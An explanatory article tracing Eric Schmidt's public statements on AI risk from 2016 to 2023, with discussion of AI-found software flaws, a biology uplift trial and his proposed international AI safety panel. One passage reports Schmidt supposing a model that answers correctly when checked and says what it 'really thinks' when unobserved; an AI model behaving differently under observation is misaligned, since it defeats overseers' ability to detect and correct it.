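# Eric Schmidt's 2023 warnings that AI could harm or kill many people

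## What Schmidt had said about AI before May 2023

Eric Schmidt is an American software engineer and executive who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. In 2023 he made three widely reported statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In May he told a Wall Street Journal summit that his concern about AI was "existential", and explained that he meant very many people could be harmed or killed. In October he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, called for an international scientific panel on AI safety, modeled on the UN's climate panel. In November he told a summit held by the news company Axios that the protections AI companies were building into their products would not be enough. Seven years earlier Schmidt was telling the public it had little to fear from AI. His interviews, essays and testimony from the years between show fairly well when his views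 changed and by how much.

*Cyberattacks, AI-human love are major challenges of artificial intelligence boom* (Colton, 2023) reports that Schmidt became Google's executive chairman after leaving the chief executive's post, and in 2015 took the same position at Alphabet, Google's new parent company. He stepped down as chairman around the end of 2017 and stayed on for a time as a technical adviser. He had a second career in national security, and from 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had created the commission, made up of 15 technologists, security officials, executives and academics, to advise on AI and defence. Schmidt therefore made his most reassuring remarks about AI while chairing or advising a company with a large stake in it, and his first detailed warnings while advising Congress on threats.

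### Existential risk in the scholarly sense

The word "existential", which Schmidt used in May 2023, has a fairly exact meaning among the scholars who use it most. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could cause "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or severely and permanently ruin that life's chances of a future worth having. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would also count, even if people survived.

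Bostrom grades risks by how many people they affect, including future generations, and how badly. To count as existential, a catastrophe must be crushing and affect all or almost all future generations. The two world wars and the Spanish flu fall far short of this, and they barely show on a graph of world population over the past century. To explain this threshold, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and only the second war would prevent all the human history that could still follow.

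An engineered disease that killed a hundred million people would be one of the worst events ever, but by this definition it would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity failed to recover. When Schmidt brushed off warnings about AI before 2021, he was mostly answering people who feared an existential catastrophe, in which machines would escape human control and end or enslave humanity. He never quite denied the separate risk that criminals or governments would deliberately misuse AI.

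### 2016 to 2018: fears from the movies

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go by four games to one. About two weeks later, on 28 March, Schmidt argued at Columbia University in New York that fears of computers running amok were the stuff of movies (Roberts, 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*). He thought so partly because AI was good at solving problems only after people had done the hard work of defining them, and AlphaGo itself had taken teams of people two years to program. He also played down the dangers in war and hacking, saying AI might be a "defensive shield" that spots and isolates abnormal activity on the world's networks, though he added, "We don't know yet." But he admitted that Google's leaders worried about AI in the hands of dictators.

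At a conference in Stockholm that June, an interviewer asked Schmidt about warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that AI could end mankind, and from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Schmidt answered that both were brilliant but neither was a computer scientist. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* quotes his reasoning at length. If machines became clever enough to want to destroy us, he said, "the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers". He again dismissed the danger as a movie, in which people race to pull plugs while an AI copies itself elsewhere. This argument, which assumes that people would notice in time, is the most specific thing he said in those years about loss of control, meaning a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

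Schmidt made his fullest statement of the optimistic case in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016), published in Fortune on 28 June 2016. Sebastian Thrun had worked with him on Google's self-driving cars, which were their main example. They argued that human drivers learn from their own mistakes but rarely from anyone else's, so people keep making the same errors and hundreds of thousands die each year, whereas when one self-driving car makes an error, all of them learn from it. They also pointed out that people once thought the Kodak camera would destroy art and electricity was too dangerous to use, and that those fears subsided once millions of people had the technology and its makers developed it "openly and collaboratively".

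They wrote that doomsday scenarios were "worth thoughtful consideration", and they pointed to research at Google and elsewhere on how to make sure that people can interrupt AI systems and how to protect those systems against cyberattack. But AI at the time did well only at narrow, repetitive tasks with many examples to learn from, and they wrote that "the hypothetical, long-term concerns are far outweighed by our excitement".

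The comparison with cameras and electricity is weaker than it looks because it relies on inventions that turned out well. Schmidt himself later compared AI with nuclear weapons. His remark about narrow tasks was sound in 2016, but it would stop being true if the technology changed, and he had reason to know how quickly that could happen. At a security conference in San Francisco in February 2017, he said he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI in his years running Google, when he doubted that machine learning would scale up or generalise beyond special-purpose tools. Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*, reports that a 2012 Google experiment changed his mind, after a network of thousands of processors learned to pick out cats in YouTube images. He still thought general AI, with the flexibility of human thought, was decades away. He said apocalyptic scenarios raised important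 philosophical questions, "but ones that we're not facing right now".

Schmidt's longest-remembered remark about AI dates from 25 May 2018, when he was asked about Elon Musk's views at the VivaTech conference in Paris. Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared research on it to summoning a demon. "I think Elon is exactly wrong," Schmidt replied, as TechCrunch reported that day. He said Musk did not understand how the technology would make every human being smarter, and called AI "so fundamentally good for humanity".

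Schmidt also said that Musk "is concerned about the possible misuse of this technology and I am too", according to the fuller quotation in the International Business Times (2018), but the headline version leaves this out. He argued that people would still invent the telephone knowing that evil people might misuse it, and would then look for a way to police the misuse. He therefore accepted that people would do harm with AI, but held that the benefits were larger. The analogy works only if society can absorb the worst misuse while it finds a way to police it. That is true of telephone fraud, but much less obviously true of a weapon that can kill a city's worth of people the first time someone uses it. Schmidt began to raise this kind of case three years later.

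### 2021 and 2022: the commission and the book

Schmidt's commission approved its final report unanimously and sent it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report's chapter on threats, NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists five: AI-made propaganda, the harvesting of personal data to target individuals, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and AI-assisted biotechnology. The commissioners warned of malicious software that mutates into thousands of forms once it is inside a computer, and noted that machine-learning tools could already find weaknesses in software. They also wrote that AI might allow someone to engineer a pathogen "for lethality or to target a genetic profile". Cyberattacks and new biology were the two examples Schmidt gave the Wall Street Journal's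 audience more than two years later, in May 2023.

Fifteen people agreed on that text, so each line is not necessarily Schmidt's own view. He and the vice chair, Robert Work, signed the covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. In it they feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts" and expected criminals and terrorists to use AI for attacks. They also called AI "the most powerful tool in generations for benefiting humanity", asked for $40 billion in federal research money, and insisted that the United States win the AI competition with China. They considered the threats real and saw them as a reason to build more AI, faster.

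Later in 2021 Schmidt published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He discussed the book with the political scientist Ian Bremmer on a podcast dated 22 January 2022, and his tone had changed a good deal since Paris. In the transcript, *We have to control AI before it controls us* (GZERO Media, 2022), Schmidt said that he and his co-authors expected AI to come near human-level intelligence within a few decades, and that "we're not ready for it as a society". He worried that a rival's AI system might take its country into a war before any human had discussed it, because events would move too fast for people. Much of the conversation, though, was about social media, addiction and children. He admitted that ten years earlier he had been "very naïve" about the internet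 as a weapon.

Schmidt's spring 2022 essay, *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, draws partly on the book but is more precise about war (Schmidt, 2022). He argued that a cyber weapon with AI in it might adapt as it spread and go well beyond its targets, and that even the state using it might not know how powerful it was. He wanted rival powers to explore limits on such weapons, but recognized that this would be harder than nuclear arms control because inspectors can count warheads, while anyone who has a trained AI system can copy it and run it on a fairly small machine. He mentioned biological warfare only in passing, as a potential use of AI.

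In May 2022 Schmidt made two sets of public remarks about AI that are hard to reconcile. At the Milken Institute's annual conference, in a talk transcribed in Swyx Mixtape's *Eric Schmidt on AI*, he predicted that AI systems would one day choose their own objectives instead of having humans choose them. The median forecast was 20 years, so he gave the date as May 2042. He thought the few machines able to do this would need to be guarded like plutonium, and that nobody had a language for discussing how to regulate them. Then on 20 May Margaret Hoover, the host of the television programme Firing Line, reminded him of the "exactly wrong" remark and asked why he was not worried about machine intelligence becoming unstoppable. He called that "a wonderful movie plot" and said "I'm not too worried about that", because so many people would be watching by then.

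Yet earlier in the same interview, in PBS's *Eric Schmidt* (2022), he had imagined asking such a machine for a drug that would kill a million people "different from me", and had proposed putting a second computer in front of the first to refuse such requests. He had also asked what would happen if a system that set its own goals went off in some inhuman direction and "we don't even know how to constrain that". He told Hoover his real worry was that people would no longer be able to tell true from false. It seems that in 2022 he took mass-casualty misuse seriously and had begun to describe loss of control as an open problem, but still dismissed loss of control when someone described it in terms taken from films.

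Two months later, at the Aspen Security Forum, he compared AI to nuclear weapons. He said the United States and China needed something like the old "no surprises" rule on nuclear tests, because each might misread the other's preparations, and "AI is that powerful". Vice's report of the event, *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes*, bluntly countered that AI had shown nothing like the destructiveness of a nuclear weapon, and that its real trouble was that it reproduced its makers' biases. That was right about AI in July 2022, but Schmidt was talking about future AI.

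### Spring 2023: ChatGPT and the call for guardrails

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Schmidt had it draft an opening statement in his voice for a House subcommittee hearing on 8 March 2023, and found the result "remarkably convincing". His own part of the testimony was mild. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2023) told the members that "the risks are real" and asked mainly for social media measures, such as knowing where content comes from and who is posting it.

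Schmidt was far more alarming two weeks later, in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson that PBS published on 23 March as *Fmr. Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the AI Revolution* (2023). He said he had never seen a revolution move so fast, noting that ChatGPT had passed 100 million users in a few months, while Gmail had taken five years. When Isaacson asked how AI would change war, Schmidt began by saying, "The biggest short-term concern is actually biological warfare." He expected the spread of the technology to allow terrorist acts "that we cannot possibly imagine". He said people who had used "raw models", the versions that exist before a company has trained them to refuse dangerous requests, found them very frightening. His examples were requests for a copy of the 1918 flu virus or for the best place to put a bomb in a building.

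Two things Schmidt told Isaacson conflicted with his own arguments of 2016. He had given open development as a reason for fears to fade, but now said the open release of software was how the unrestrained models might reach dangerous people. He had also trusted humans to notice a machine going wrong, but now described a model that learns to give the right answer when someone is checking it and to say "what it really thinks" when nobody is. He said that problem was unsolved. He offered no evidence that any model behaved this way at the time, but the possibility is enough to defeat the off-switch argument he made in Stockholm.

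He brought the message to a bigger audience on 2 April, on ABC's Sunday programme This Week. ABC News titled its clip *Artificial intelligence needs 'appropriate guardrails'* (2023). Guardrails are measures that a developer adds to a model to prevent harmful output or actions. Schmidt compared AI with social media, which he said he and others had released with too simple an idea of how people would use it. "People have died over social media," he said, though nobody had intended that. He said the industry now faced a "reckoning" over how to keep AI from causing similar harm. He mentioned people falling in love with their AI tutors, and then said, as Colton quotes him, "I'm much more worried about the use in biology, or in cyberattacks". He was worried "especially" about manipulation of democratic politics, so mass killing did not yet top his list every time he spoke. According to Prakash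 (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says the tech sector faces a 'reckoning'*, he wanted an industry organisation to set controls on how people use the technology.

Within days he told the Australian Financial Review that concerns about AI were legitimate and might even be understated (PYMNTS, *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop 'Guardrails' For AI*, 2023). But he opposed the six-month pause in development that Musk and others were asking for, because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, 2023).

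In early May he returned to the Milken conference, where a year before he had predicted that self-directing machines would arrive in 2042. "I didn't believe this a year ago," he told Yahoo Finance, adding that the industry had been through a "watershed moment". Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI* (2023) takes "this" to mean the speed of the change ChatGPT had brought about. That reading is consistent with his earlier warnings, since the dangers he listed that day, misinformation, bioweapons and cyberattacks, had all been in his commission's report. He compared ChatGPT to a college student with an A in English and "a C or a D in facts", and said that technologies usually took about a decade to show what they would transform. He wanted the country that had invented the technology to put guardrails in place while keeping its lead over the Europeans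 and the Chinese.

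## May 2023: the warning about cyberattacks and new biology

Three weeks after the Milken conference, Schmidt spoke at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London. NDTV, which has the fullest quotation, dates the talk to a Wednesday, as does Bove's *Society's refusal to have enough babies is what will save it* (2023), which Fortune published that day, 24 May. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses 'existential risk' and could kill many people* gives the day as Tuesday, which looks like a mistake.

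"My concern with AI is actually existential," Schmidt said, defining existential risk as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He described "scenarios not today but reasonably soon" in which AI systems could find zero-day exploits or "discover new kinds of biology". A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker does not yet know about. "This is fiction today but the reasoning is likely to be true," he said. When it happened, he wanted people to know how to make sure such systems "are not misused by evil people". Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023) also quotes the definition with four "manys", while Information Age prints three.

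He also explained his worry by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes enriched uranium, which is scarce. "We are alive today because it was really hard to get that," he said. He thought the spread of AI would be extremely difficult to control. The argument is that a dangerous technology stays limited to a few people only while some necessary ingredient is hard to obtain, so it matters whether AI attacks require such an ingredient.

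He offered little remedy that day. According to Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023), he doubted that the United States would set up a new regulator for AI and called the problem "a broader question for society". The same article wrongly lists massive job losses among his worries. Schmidt told the summit that falling birth rates would leave "too many jobs and not enough people" for at least 30 years, and that AI would probably do more good than harm to the workforce. Fortune's headline about low birth rates saving society from AI's "existential threat" conflates his view on jobs with his view on mass death.

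### Two meanings of "existential"

Schmidt said existential risk "is defined as" many people harmed or killed, but that is not the standard definition. Scholars usually use Bostrom's, which covers only extinction or permanent ruin. A cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a winter and killed two million people would meet Schmidt's definition but not Bostrom's, because the survivors would rebuild. A global tyranny that could never be overthrown would meet Bostrom's definition even if it killed comparatively few people.

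Schmidt's version also sets no lower limit on how serious the harm must be. A theft from a hundred million bank accounts would harm very many people, and his wording doesn't exclude it, though he can't have meant that. He never said how many deaths he had in mind.

Evidence for Schmidt's claim is therefore mostly not evidence for the scholars' claim. Someone could consistently think that AI is quite likely to help kill a million people and very unlikely to end the species. Schmidt later used a better term. At a forum held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), apparently in January 2024, he predicted "the possibility of extreme risk events" within the next decade, and in February 2025 he told the BBC that he was talking about "extreme risk".

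### What "new kinds of biology" meant

In the London quotations, Schmidt refers to a new kind of biology but does not use the word "bioweapon". Taken literally, his phrase could describe something useful, such as an enzyme, and only his remark about evil people shows that he meant something harmful. He had named bioweapons and cyberattacks earlier at Milken, though Fox Business paraphrases him there rather than quoting him.

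His own words from the previous September are clearer. The Washington Times (2022) quotes him telling reporters that the "biggest issue" with AI would be "its use in biological conflict". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bioweapons Designed by AI*, he says that bad actors will be able to use large biological databases to "generate things which hurt human beings", mentions new viruses, and calls this "a very near-term concern". By May 2023 he had been warning about biological threats for at least eight months, and if anything he had become more cautious about the timing.

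Schmidt later repeated both warnings. *These Are AI's 'Most Obvious' Risks, According to Google's Former CEO* (Shibu, 2024) reports that he named biological threats and cyberattacks on a podcast that November. He was most explicit in the interview in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, which AI News (2025) covered on 13 February. He feared "a bad biological attack from some evil person", and described an "Osama Bin Laden" figure who takes over some part of modern life and uses it against innocent people. He also named North Korea, Iran and Russia.

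A government can already employ trained biologists and hackers, so AI would mainly speed up its existing work. A terrorist working alone or in a small group has almost none of this expertise and would gain far more from a machine that supplies it. Schmidt's uranium argument is about this kind of attacker. Both cases are misuse, because people do the harm on purpose. In the quoted London remarks, Schmidt did not mention AI systems that act on their own.

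### Cyberattacks: the forecast and the record

Hospitals, power grids, water plants, and food and fuel deliveries all depend on software. An attacker who breaks into that software can shut them down, and people die if they go long enough without treatment, clean water or heat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that attacks on single hospitals can already put lives at risk. To kill on the scale Schmidt described, an attack would have to hit a great many such places at once, or keep a large region without power or water for weeks.

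For a long time, few people had the skill to find an unknown flaw in well-tested software and work out how to exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could do both better than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities, and developed many working exploits, without human steering.

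Anthropic gave the model to selected companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. It reported on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the flaws they checked to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical.

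Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to make them look formidable. The security firm VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has been checking Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This suggests that the headline numbers overstate the danger by roughly a factor of two. The main finding still holds, because half of several thousand serious flaws is far more than a human team could find in the time. Garrity too calls such tools "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities.

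The dispute over repairs is harder to settle. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that by November Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which showed 202 repairs in September when Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by May, so 217 can't be the total for the whole project, as Poireault (2026) treats it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Even so, a huge backlog remains. Anthropic said in May that some volunteer maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

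The surge in disclosed flaws goes well beyond one company's project. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. Outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere suggest that hurried patching is causing failures.

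So far attackers seem to have gained much less than defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Much of that fall came from the firms disclosing far more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same, but a sceptic of Schmidt's warning can fairly point to the lack of any increase in that number. VulnCheck counted 442 catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, and had identified only two that anyone had exploited in real attacks.

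These results come from a period when defenders had a head start. Large technology firms can also patch quickly, but a small hospital or a town's water company often can't. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure (Axios's report, carried in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Several of the signatories sell AI models, security or both. They also hoped that a "defenders' window" could make the digital world "much more secure", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

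That window is the closest AI equivalent of Schmidt's scarce uranium. Once a model has the skill, the barrier is access to the model, and for a while only Anthropic and the organisations it chose could use Mythos Preview. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models "soon", while uranium enrichment has stayed difficult for eighty years. The comparison therefore supports Schmidt's point that AI would be harder to contain.

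By the end of 2026 AI had gone beyond the example he gave in London. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, though neither result affected any system in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine. These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so everyone who relies on the affected methods has to replace them, whereas a maker can patch an ordinary software flaw.

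Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency. They told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods. But they now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and companies do not usually speed up like that over a remote risk. A hospital or power company with old equipment will probably take longer to switch.

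### Biology: what beginners could do with AI

An engineered disease is a more direct route to mass death than a cyberattack, because a contagious disease keeps spreading without further action by the attacker. Would-be attackers may mainly lack practical skill. Much laboratory work depends on knowledge gained by doing it, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or tell whether they are healthy. If AI can teach this to anyone, it will remove one of the main barriers to making such a disease.

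Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

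Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

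This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is also a little unsettling that five beginners completed the core tasks without AI, although the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

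The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They say newer, specialised systems make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, where their participants often got wrong answers. They add that in other studies, trained scientists have worked faster with AI because they can tell when it is wrong. The trial tested beginners, so it did not measure the threat from a capable biologist with bad intentions.

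The trial also did not test Schmidt's claim that AI would discover new biology, because the participants used methods that biologists already know. A model could be poor at coaching beginners and still be good at designing something new for an expert, or the other way round. The trial is therefore evidence against the fear that a chatbot would soon let almost anyone make a virus, but it provides little evidence about Schmidt's forecast.

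### Could "reasonably soon" have been wrong?

In London, Schmidt forecast two things that AI systems "will be able to" do. He mentioned deaths in defining the risk, but never said that they would happen or how likely they were. Many of the headlines did not make this clear.

Schmidt's forecast about software flaws came true in a little under three years, which fairly fits "reasonably soon." He deserves credit, though perhaps less than it first seems. His own commission had written in 2021 that machine-learning tools could already find weaknesses in software, so "fiction today" understated what AI could do even when he said it. But in May 2023 no machine could yet find thousands of weaknesses in the world's best-defended software with almost no human help.

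The biological forecast is much harder to score, because "new kinds of biology" could cover a harmless protein as well as a plague. His 2022 remark about new viruses would make a better test, because it describes a result someone could check and "very near-term" at least implies a few years.

Schmidt said "reasonably soon" without giving a date, so no particular day could have proved him wrong. If models had still been unable to find serious flaws in 2028, he could have said that the ability was coming. That answer would have looked worse with each year of a long stall in AI progress, so the claim was not empty, but his listeners had to decide when to give up on it.

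Once the capability exists, several more things must go wrong to cause mass death. Someone who intends to kill has to get hold of the model and find a flaw in a system that lives depend on. The operators have to leave the flaw unpatched, and then the backups have to fail across a wide area. The figures on flaws and patches cover the early steps and hardly anything about the later ones. A few years without such a disaster would not refute the warning, because the defenders' work in 2026 was meant to prevent one and may succeed. Schmidt's prediction at NTI has the same weakness, even though he gave it a ten-year deadline. He predicted the "possibility" of extreme events, and a decade without one would not show that they had been impossible.

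## October 2023: the proposal for an international panel on AI safety

In London Schmidt had doubted the United States would create a regulator for AI, and for most of that spring he hadn't wanted one. In April, when he rejected the six-month pause, he also said any government response would be "clumsy" because so few officials understood the technology. Prakash quotes him as favouring "letting the industry try to get its act together". He saw a danger in this too, since companies might fall into a "race to the bottom" and release systems without knowing what they were doing.

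In May, on NBC's Meet the Press, he proposed preventing such a race through an agreement among "the key players". Hetzner reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to...* that he thought early government rules were "always written in a restrictive way". Schmidt did not explain what would stop a company from breaking the agreement to get ahead.

On 7 June he spoke in Washington at an event co-hosted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute. "Everybody is screwing it up," he said of governments' attempts to regulate AI. He hoped the European Union would not implement its draft AI Act, which he thought would prohibit any use of open-source software for AI. The Record based the headline *US needs an AI czar to help regulate risky technology* on another of his remarks that day. The transcript, FDD's *Thinking Forward After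 the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), shows that by "czar" he meant a senior White House official who would coordinate the government's own scattered work on AI.

At the same event, Schmidt defined extreme risk as the ability to harm more than 10,000 people, a figure he called arbitrary. He had not given a number in London two weeks earlier. He used "existential risk" in its stricter sense, "getting rid of all humans on the planet".

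A reporter asked Schmidt about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can enter nuclear sites. Schmidt said it was "a pretty big jump" to have government inspectors reading people's code, but that it might be necessary. He also thought China might have the same list of extreme risks as the United States, but that nobody would know until the two countries talked, and he wasn't sure who should hold those talks. The panel he proposed four months later would have had no inspectors, but would have given governments shared facts to discuss.

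### The op-ed and the Carnegie summary

Schmidt and Suleyman, who by then had also co-founded the AI company Inflection, published their proposal in the Financial Times on 19 October, in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The article begins with lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where its main risks lie. It argues that politicians must know what they are regulating, and why, before they can do it properly, and that calls to "just regulate" are therefore as simplistic as calls to press on.

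Schmidt and Suleyman proposed an independent body of experts called the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). It would regularly report which models exist, what they can do, who is using them and where they might be in three years. Computer scientists and researchers would run it, not diplomats or political appointees. Like the IPCC, it would gather existing findings rather than do basic research, and it would not propose policies. They thought this would keep it cheap and help it avoid "the conflicts of interest that inevitably come with a more active role".

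That last argument is only partly right. Scientists who recommend a law may start to slant their findings in its favour, and a panel that makes no recommendations avoids this. But members' salaries and shareholdings also create conflicts of interest. An AI company's employee who helps judge how dangerous the company's models are has a conflict even if the panel never recommends a law.

On 27 October 2023, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a summary of the plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Seven people signed it, including Schmidt, Suleyman, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The panel would deal only with safety and security and would have no regulatory power. The signatories wanted it to have members from around the world, and stable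 funding so that its analysis could be fully independent. The panel would also protect companies' intellectual property to encourage them to share detailed information.

Eight days after the op-ed, the seven went beyond it on one point. They proposed that the panel help produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed, and develop internationally recognised benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. This blurred the line between assessing and researching, because designing a test is a kind of research. The choice of tests also affects whose models look dangerous.

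The summary ends with matters for further discussion: how to fund the panel, win broad international support for it, govern it and keep it out of political controversy. Neither document settles who would choose the scientists.

### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries, and hundreds of scientists write its reports as volunteers. They may discuss the effects of different policies but do not tell governments which to adopt, according to the IPCC (2024).

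Governments take part in nearly every stage of an IPCC report, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains. They agree on the outline and budget and nominate experts, from whom an elected bureau picks the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to make sure any change is consistent with the full report. The full report, which is much longer, does not need line-by-line approval. The whole cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

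Schmidt and Suleyman borrowed the IPCC's scientific role but left out most of its intergovernmental one. Government involvement gives IPCC reports much of their political weight, because a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later as just scientists' opinion. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that scientific rigour alone does not win political acceptance for AI panels, but that involving governments slows the work and can dilute the findings.

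The objection that an IPCC for AI would be too slow applies mainly to the IPCC's requirement for government approval, which Schmidt and Suleyman dropped from their proposal. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* recounts that the IPCC first reported a "discernible human influence on global climate" seven years after its founding. AI went from AlphaGo to ChatGPT in less time. A panel of scientists who don't need government approval can publish every year, and two such groups have since done so or begun to. However, governments have less reason to feel bound by such a panel's findings.

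The panel's dependence on companies is a more serious weakness. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to the firms that build it. Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could influence what those firms share. Schmidt and Suleyman argued that a trusted panel would create an expectation of openness even before any law required it, and that it could collect public information when firms did not share their own.

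This might work with a company that wants a reputation for safety, but it is less likely to work with one whose test results are alarming, because it has the most to lose by sharing them. Public information can also leave out the most important facts. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced the weaknesses in internet cryptography, so a panel working from published material could do little more than repeat the announcement.

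### Critics, and the authors' own interests

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a body like the IPCC within days of the op-ed. He also hoped for AI equivalents of the CERN physics laboratory and the atomic energy agency (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, 2023). Others attacked the proposal, naming Schmidt.

Lewis (2023), in *AI hysteria is out of control*, agreed that politicians needed to know what they were regulating, but thought the experts were the main source of alarm and confusion. Lewis feared that a panel would move the debate into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies", and that the resulting rules would protect the largest firms from competition. Lewis wrongly said the panel would regulate AI, but an official panel of experts could crowd out dissent without regulating anything.

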